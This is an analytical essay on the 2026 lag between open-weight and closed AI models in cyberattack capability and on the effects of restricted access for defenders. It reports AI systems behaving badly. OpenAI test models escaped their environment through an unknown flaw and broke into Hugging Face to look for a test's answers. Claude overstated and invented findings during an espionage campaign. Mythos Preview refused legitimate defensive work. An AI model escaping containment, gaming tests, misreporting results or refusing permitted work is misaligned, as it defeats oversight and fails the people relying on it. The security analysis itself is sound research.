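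An open-weight model's score usually doesn't match an earlier closed model's exactly. Suppose the best closed model scores 40% in January, a new one scores 60% in April, and an open-weight model scores 50% in July. The open-weight model beats the closed model from six months earlier but not the one from three months earlier, so the lag is between three and six months. Drawing a straight line between the two closed scores would give a lag of four and a half months, but that estimate relies on guessed scores for models that nobody released. The uncertainty is greatest after a sudden jump in scores like Mythos Preview's.

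Open-weight developers took four months to reach the level of Opus 4.6, but we can't infer from this how long they would need to reach the level of Mythos Preview, which was already two months old when GLM-5.2 came out.

### The measurements from July to October

AISI published its first estimate in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest 18 tasks need only a general technical background, while the hardest 8 would suit someone with at least ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

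GLM-5.2 did worse on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and on average got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It could have stalled because it lacked the security skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI combined this result with the one from the short tasks to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, but gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them than simulated attacks. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

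The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run.

| | Cost of a 100-million-token range run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On short tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. An attacker could buy about 70 range runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs would be little use on The Last Ones, where V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they could help on tasks that V4-Pro solves occasionally.

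The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar estimate. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into one score, much as Epoch AI does for its index. It found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability and to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in general ability. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in cyber work and six months behind overall.

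CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with newer closed models. Its ExploitBench figures give the share of all the benchmark's milestones that a model reached.

| Model | ExploitBench | Difficult capture-the-flag tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Closed models improved so much in the spring that a lag of four months left GLM-5.2 far behind the best of them.

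Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together before its weights came out. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that K3 reached 32% of the milestones on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 was 21%, so scores on this benchmark can shift by a few points between tests. The leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 completed no full exploits on the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20.

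K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The size of the lag depends heavily on the measure. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, which puts K3 about five months behind on average progress. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, which puts K3 about three months behind on first completion, although Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. K3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview on full exploits, so the lag there could not yet be measured.

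In October, Epoch AI published a longer estimate in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry, 2026). Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, about the same as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. At first sight this suggests that the lag had stopped shrinking or had grown.

The difference between Epoch AI's estimate and AISI's may only reflect a different starting date. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), describes the finding as a comparison between today's best open-weight model and the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Z.ai had announced the open-weight model, GLM-5.3, two months earlier, in August. If Epoch AI counted back from October, subtracting release dates as AISI does would give a lag of four to five months. A lag counted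 from today includes the time since the open-weight model's release, so it keeps growing until someone releases a better one.

Open-weight models seem to be closer to the frontier in general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts their average lag since January at four months on Epoch AI's general index, up slightly from three months in an October 2025 analysis.

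### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models ran in the same scaffold with standard security tools and could use up to 200 million tokens per attempt. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it. The first range, Doing Life, is a small corporate network with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In the advanced version, the machines have up-to-date patches, and the model starts outside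 the network with no login credentials. The third range is Zero Energy, which the two GPT-6 Astra models had solved.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The difference of one success on each of the first two ranges is too small to show that K3.1 Pro is better or to rule out a sizeable advantage for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5's true success rate were 50% and K3.1 Pro's were 25%, K3.1 Pro would still match or beat Mythos 5 in about one in six tests with ten attempts per model. But a gap that large is less likely given the results on Doing Life, where K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

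K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and outsiders could download it nearly five months after. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held", but the open-weight models that arrive after this delay have become more capable. In July an open-weight model typically got stuck a third of the way through The Last Ones, and by November anyone could download one that sometimes completes an attack on a network with basic protections.

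*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. AISI gave no equivalent figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also pay for failed attempts. If these cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost $140 at a rate of three in ten, and $420 at the advanced range's rate of one in ten. Failed attempts may well cost more, since a stuck model can keep going until it runs out of tokens. Even so, the cost is small compared with what a criminal group could earn from one real company.

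As is usual for ranges, neither Doing Life range had people defending it, and AISI had planted a route through both. AISI also didn't test exploit development, the skill in which Kimi K3 had been furthest behind.

### What Moonshot and Z.ai did before releasing their weights

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot responded when it noticed its model getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. The company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

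Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained on everything. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the normal protections switched on. The models had the source code, a short hint and three attempts to build an exploit that took control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on everything | 90.5% |
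| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's open-weight model. All four scores would fit a test of 21 tasks, with Kimi K3 solving 7, Kimi K3.1 Pro solving 19 with the data and 17 without it, and DeepSeek's model solving 18. If the test was that small, removing the data made a difference of only two tasks, which could easily be chance. Even if the effect is real, the released model still scored far higher than Kimi K3 and slightly lower than DeepSeek's model, which was already free to use.

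The removal doesn't seem to have stopped K3.1 Pro from attacking networks, since AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5 afterwards. The model also accepted every task AISI gave it, without a jailbreak. And anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train it further on security material, as AISLE does with other open models.

Moonshot says it doesn't want open-weight models to advance the frontier of cyber ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule only limits Moonshot's models relative to closed ones, so they can become more dangerous whenever a closed developer releases something better. AISI's results also cast some doubt on whether K3.1 Pro is behind, because AISI found no clear difference on its ranges between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, which was more than four months old when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. Moonshot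 could still be right about exploit development, which AISI didn't test.

Z.ai instead delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but only the training stays with the model after someone downloads it.

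Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai also replaced the permissive MIT licence, though licence terms are unlikely to deter criminals. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which was less than five months old when Z.ai published the weights. The gap was larger on ExploitGym, where GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits with two hours per flaw, while Mythos Preview had built 157. These comparisons mix results from different testers, so they give only a rough idea of the lag.

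Closed models may have almost no lead in finding flaws. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for this skill, slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best models now score too close together on such benchmarks to show much difference between them, but the result fits the earlier evidence that the best closed models' advantage is in developing exploits.

Outside researchers soon confirmed that GLM-5.3 could build serious exploits. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, used it on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For each of six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. In July, the best open-weight model had completed no exploits on ExploitBench.

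### How open-weight developers catch up

K3.1 Pro shows how much a model can improve without a new base. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes it as Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of types of task. This raised its score on Moonshot's exploit test from 33.3% to 90.5% in about three months. In May, Iozzo had similarly concluded from GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 that post-training matters more than a model's architecture.

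Security work suits reinforcement learning because software can check the results. An exploit either takes over the program or doesn't, so a developer can run thousands of attempts and train on the successful ones without an expert to mark them. The developer needs a lot of computing power but doesn't need access to a stronger model. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

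Moonshot's comparison suggests that most of the skill comes from general training, which agrees with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. The version of K3.1 Pro trained without the security data kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Some of that improvement may come from security material that Moonshot failed to remove, since ordinary programming data contains many bug fixes.

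The other explanation is distillation, or training on a rival model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 was strong on standard benchmarks but weak on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for attacks, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of exploits. AISI and CAISI tested the US models with those safeguards off, which revealed abilities that a company copying Claude through its public service could hardly have seen.

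The argument is plausible, but the same pattern would appear without distillation, because exploits take many steps and a moderate gap in general ability can therefore become a large gap on exploits. If copying were the main way to catch up, the gap in exploits should also have lasted, because the classifiers stayed in place. Instead, K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's exploit test more than doubled, and GLM-5.3 started building exploits for Firefox. Distillation may still have helped with the general programming ability that these models started from.

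How long the lead lasts depends partly on how trailing developers improve their models. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait for a rival's model and get access to it, so limiting access would slow it down. Limiting access does much less to slow a developer that trains its model on tasks that software can mark.

### Why the true lead may be longer or shorter

Some features of the tests make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI says its July set-up probably underestimated them slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of each one. A fixed token limit can also disadvantage a model that uses many tokens but is cheap to run. Opus 4.6 cost $85 for 100 million tokens, and GLM-5.2 could have used about 185 million for the same money. AISI's limit in December was twice as high, but the ranges were different too, so we can't tell how much difference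 the limit made.

Poor hosting can also exaggerate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that people with private tests often run Chinese models through companies other than the developer, which may serve the models badly. CAISI guarded against this by running GLM-5.2 itself and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

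Public benchmarks, by contrast, seem to understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two according to the same analysis. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, and open-weight developers may gain more from it. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on programming, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test of CAISI's own. This is a reason to trust results from AISI's new ranges more than scores on ExploitBench, which is public, even though the ranges involve fewer attempts.

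Small samples make estimates of the lag more uncertain. CAISI's combined cyber score for Kimi K3 had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from one benchmark with 41 tasks. Choosing a different test can also change the estimated lag by months, as it did for GLM-5.2.

All of these figures leave out models that closed developers haven't released. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* reports that Epoch AI said the same about its general index. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four and a half months after the release, the developer had the ability seven and a half months before the public did. This kind of lead is already producing results, since the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December were found with unreleased models. Open-weight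 developers have unreleased models too. Moonshot, for example, hasn't released the version of K3.1 Pro that solved 90.5% of its exploit tasks.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to solve the Zero Energy range, in September 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail released closed models by four to seven months, one should solve the range between January and April 2027. In an assessment that AISI cites, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly says that open-weight models are likely to reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027.

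## Have access restrictions helped defenders more than attackers?

When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, anyone could download a model that came close to Mythos Preview on one exploit benchmark. By then, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months. How much that head start helped depends on how much repair work defenders finished during those months. A known flaw is just as open to attack until it is fixed, and a fix protects only the people who install it.

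### The head start in days

Suppose attackers get an equally capable model five months after selected defenders do. In that time, people have to find a flaw, check and report it, release a fix, and install it on the affected machines.

Anthropic says a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing details, so that users can update. If no fix appears, the finder usually publishes after 90 days. The table uses these figures for the last two steps and assumed times for the first two.

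| Days needed | Everything goes well | Slow maintainer | Long queue before the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Check and report it | 7 | 7 | 90 |
| Release a fix | 14 | 90 | 14 |
| Install the fix | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 96 | 172 | 179 |
| Compared with 150 days | 54 days early | 22 days late | 29 days late |

The result depends on how long attackers take to catch up. A lag of four months leaves enough time for only the first case, while seven months is enough for all three. Estimates of the lag in 2026 cover that whole range.

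For Mythos Preview, the five months ran from 7 April to 7 September, so maintainers had to release a fix by about 24 July to give users 45 days to install it. A later fix can still help, because an attacker with a good model may not find that flaw.

Some companies are trying to shorten the last step. Cloudflare has spoken to security teams that now aim to install a fix within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare doubts this is safe where regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken anything else, takes a day. When it let a model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. Cloudflare, which sells defences that sit in front of vulnerable software, recommends using such defences so that a delay matters less. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt similarly want AI systems that suggest other protections to hospitals and utilities when patching isn't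 feasible.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In the first month or so, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

Anthropic didn't say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed in total, but some examples are encouraging. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix, so they can't calculate a patching rate for them.

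Open-source software is easier to follow, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of its findings there. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
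| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 findings, of all severity levels, that Anthropic had reported to them. By May, they had patched 14% of the high- and critical-severity ones, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Many of the reports were also recent.

The biggest delays came before the maintainers heard anything. The outside firms had not yet reviewed 31,590 candidates, and they had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had reported after review. Some of those may be duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. A better model doesn't shorten this queue, which appears in the last column of the earlier table.

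VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, is harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and calls this "a staggering failure". KIberblick explains that Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every patch maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. Comparing fixes with all 37,966 findings is also unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws nobody has told them about.

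VulnCheck's figures over time are harder to dismiss. On 8 September, a day after the five months ended, the ledger listed 26,153 findings and 202 fixes. If it undercounted fixes by as much then as it did in November, maintainers had actually patched about 600. By 2 November, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 more findings but marked only 15 more as fixed.

The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 over the same eight weeks. VulnCheck thinks other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. A change in record-keeping may explain part of this sudden jump. But if VulnCheck is right, the ability to find these flaws had already spread well beyond Glasswing, to attackers as well as honest researchers.

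Anthropic has responded by passing more of the checking to maintainers who agree to it. It had reported 1,129 findings without outside review by May and 3,225 by November. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offers projects free scans by Anthropic's strongest models and acknowledges that human checking remains the bottleneck. KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning service and checks every finding before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it has reported. That is a small sample from an interested party, but it suggests maintainers will fix most of what they receive when the reports are few and well checked.

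The fastest patching that Anthropic describes used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies not having to wait for volunteer maintainers. The same advantage probably explains much of the Glasswing partners' success. The open-source count includes flaws found by Claude models that anyone could buy, so not all of the 629 patches are a benefit of restricted access.

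### What the restrictions cost defenders

During the head start, companies and agencies outside Glasswing had less capable tools than those inside it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lacked access in April (Tech Brew, 2026). Axios reported in June that high token costs and changing access rules made it practically impossible for small and medium-sized businesses to use the best models consistently.

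Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, thinks these companies lost little. He told Axios that a company without access to Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on its code and still find "a ton of vulnerabilities". The 2,100 patches made with Opus 4.7 support this. If a company already knows of more flaws than it can fix, a model that finds more is of little help, except in deciding which to fix first.

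In August, Anthropic found a way to give business customers some of the benefit of Mythos 5 without direct access to it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), these customers can have the model scan their code and get the results. An attacker who takes over a customer's account could still read those results, but couldn't give the model other tasks. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work.

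Defenders with access couldn't always get the model's help either. Cloudflare received Mythos Preview without the extra safeguards on public models, but the model still refused some legitimate work. It refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then did so after an unrelated change to the project's environment, though the code was the same. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit. The same request could get different answers on different runs. Such refusals waste defenders' time without reliably stopping attackers, and Cloudflare concluded that they can't serve as a complete safety boundary.

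Public models with safeguards refuse cyber tasks more often. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. An attacker can choose GLM-5.2, and so can a defender that has the hardware and staff to run it.

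### GLM-5.2 and the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that in July the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after leading commercial models blocked its requests. Its staff had to submit large numbers of real attack commands to find out what the intruder had done, and the providers' safeguards couldn't tell the staff from an attacker.

With GLM-5.2 helping to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, Hugging Face's team worked out which credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, no stolen passwords or attacker data left the company. Hugging Face says a separate AI-assisted monitoring system raised the alarm, and doesn't name the model behind it, so Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI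 model*, goes a little too far in crediting GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack.

The intruder had the access that Hugging Face lacked. The attack came from OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) says it was testing them with reduced refusals and the usual classifiers off. The models used a previously unknown flaw to escape, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme.

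In this case the restrictions hindered the victim and did nothing to stop the attack, because they apply to customers, not to a developer's own tests. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises companies to set up a capable model on their own machines before they need it.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, goes further and argues that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the abilities attackers have. His business depends on such models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face is an unusually well-equipped defender, so its success is weak evidence of what a hospital could do with the same model.

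### What state and criminal attackers had

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

The attackers ran a generally available model in Claude Code and misled it about the purpose of the work. They used mostly public security tools but built their own framework to connect them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The attackers also had a triage problem. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so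 people had to check its claims.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated. The cases run from December 2025 to August 2026.

| Attacker | Access to Claude | What else the attacker had | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Public models | Its own malware and automated workflows | More than 20 organisations targeted |
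| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Public models | An automated system for finding flaws, with a growing store of notes | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Public models, partly through stolen keys | Large collections of stolen logins | Data from thousands of organisations |
| A lone French-speaking activist | Public models, through stolen keys | A home-made scanner and agent framework | At least four websites breached |

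(A key here is the code that lets a program use a paid AI account. Someone who steals one gets the model at the owner's expense and under the owner's name.)

All of these attackers had a scaffold, and most had built at least part of it themselves. Their expertise varied much more. The Russian group behaved like professional spies, while the ShinyHunters operators often didn't understand the systems they were in and left the details to the AI. In a separate study of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from the rest. This supports the view that the system around the model matters, but the people studied all had much the same models.

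According to Anthropic, none of these attackers had a restricted model. Across all the misuse it reported, including fraud and surveillance, the only case involving Fable or a Mythos-class model was distillation. Anthropic has an interest in reporting that its restrictions worked, and it can see only how its own models are used.

Other companies have documented similar attacks. In July the security firm Sysdig reported what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack. In November Google described what it called the first fully automated cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The two firms presumably define "automated" differently. Google found that such tools are fast but leave obvious traces, which fits the poor evasion scores in Irregular's tests. In another attack, an intruder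 using a tool called CyberStrikeAI took over three servers at an internet provider within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, 2026, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*).

### Who got hold of restricted models

A small group of outsiders in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had been using it regularly since, though not for security work, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's source supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly still had access more than two weeks after the announcement, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

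Nobody has reported any harm from this. But the group seems to have had little trouble getting in, and a foreign intelligence service that did the same would have kept its access secret rather than demonstrate it to Bloomberg.

The restrictions stopped at least one determined attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal group that failed where the forum members had succeeded. The group stole keys from an AI company and attacked about thirty other AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed.

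Distillation is a slower way to acquire a model's abilities. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says Anthropic has accused seven Chinese AI labs of it, including Moonshot and the maker of GLM. In the largest case, operators linked to Alibaba used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts and sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak. Those requests went to Opus models, which were sold to the public, so restricting Mythos would not have prevented them.

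### What the lack of visible Mythos attacks can show

Most of the documented intrusions didn't require a model as capable as Mythos. The attackers relied heavily on stolen logins, deceptive messages and unpatched systems. Anthropic writes that AI adds more risk across an entire attack than through new exploits alone. Restricting the best model can't have done much to prevent attacks like these, and the basic precautions that Axios's experts recommend would do more.

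But attackers use the tools they can get. We would see attacks that rely on public models and none that rely on Mythos whether the restrictions worked or attackers had no use for Mythos. The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report did want new flaws, and one of its automated workflows, using public models, found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. With a model better at developing exploits, the group would probably have done more damage. The Hugging Face breach shows that leading models can find and use unknown flaws against a real company.

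VulnCheck, which takes a different view of the danger, has linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers have exploited only two of them. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since early repair would also keep the number low. It also doesn't show that defenders' head start worked, because if attackers normally exploited 1% of such flaws, two or fewer of the 442 would be exploited about 18% of the time by chance alone. VulnCheck can also match attacks only to public flaws, and most of Anthropic's findings are still secret.

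Even a victim that detects an attack may not know what carried it out. Hugging Face first guessed that its intruder ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, but it was neither. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no record with any developer, and a careful spy may stay hidden for years.

The restrictions have probably helped defenders more than attackers so far. Glasswing's partners repaired many flaws in widely used products, and there is no public evidence that anyone used Mythos in a malicious attack. The benefit went mainly to large organisations that could fix their own code. Open-source projects had received fixes for only a small share of the flaws Anthropic found by the time comparable open-weight models arrived. Those models are so new that we wouldn't expect to see much of their effect yet. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi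 K3.1 Pro only in November, and attacks can take months to become public. Anthropic, for example, did not publish its account of attacks that began in December 2025 until September 2026.
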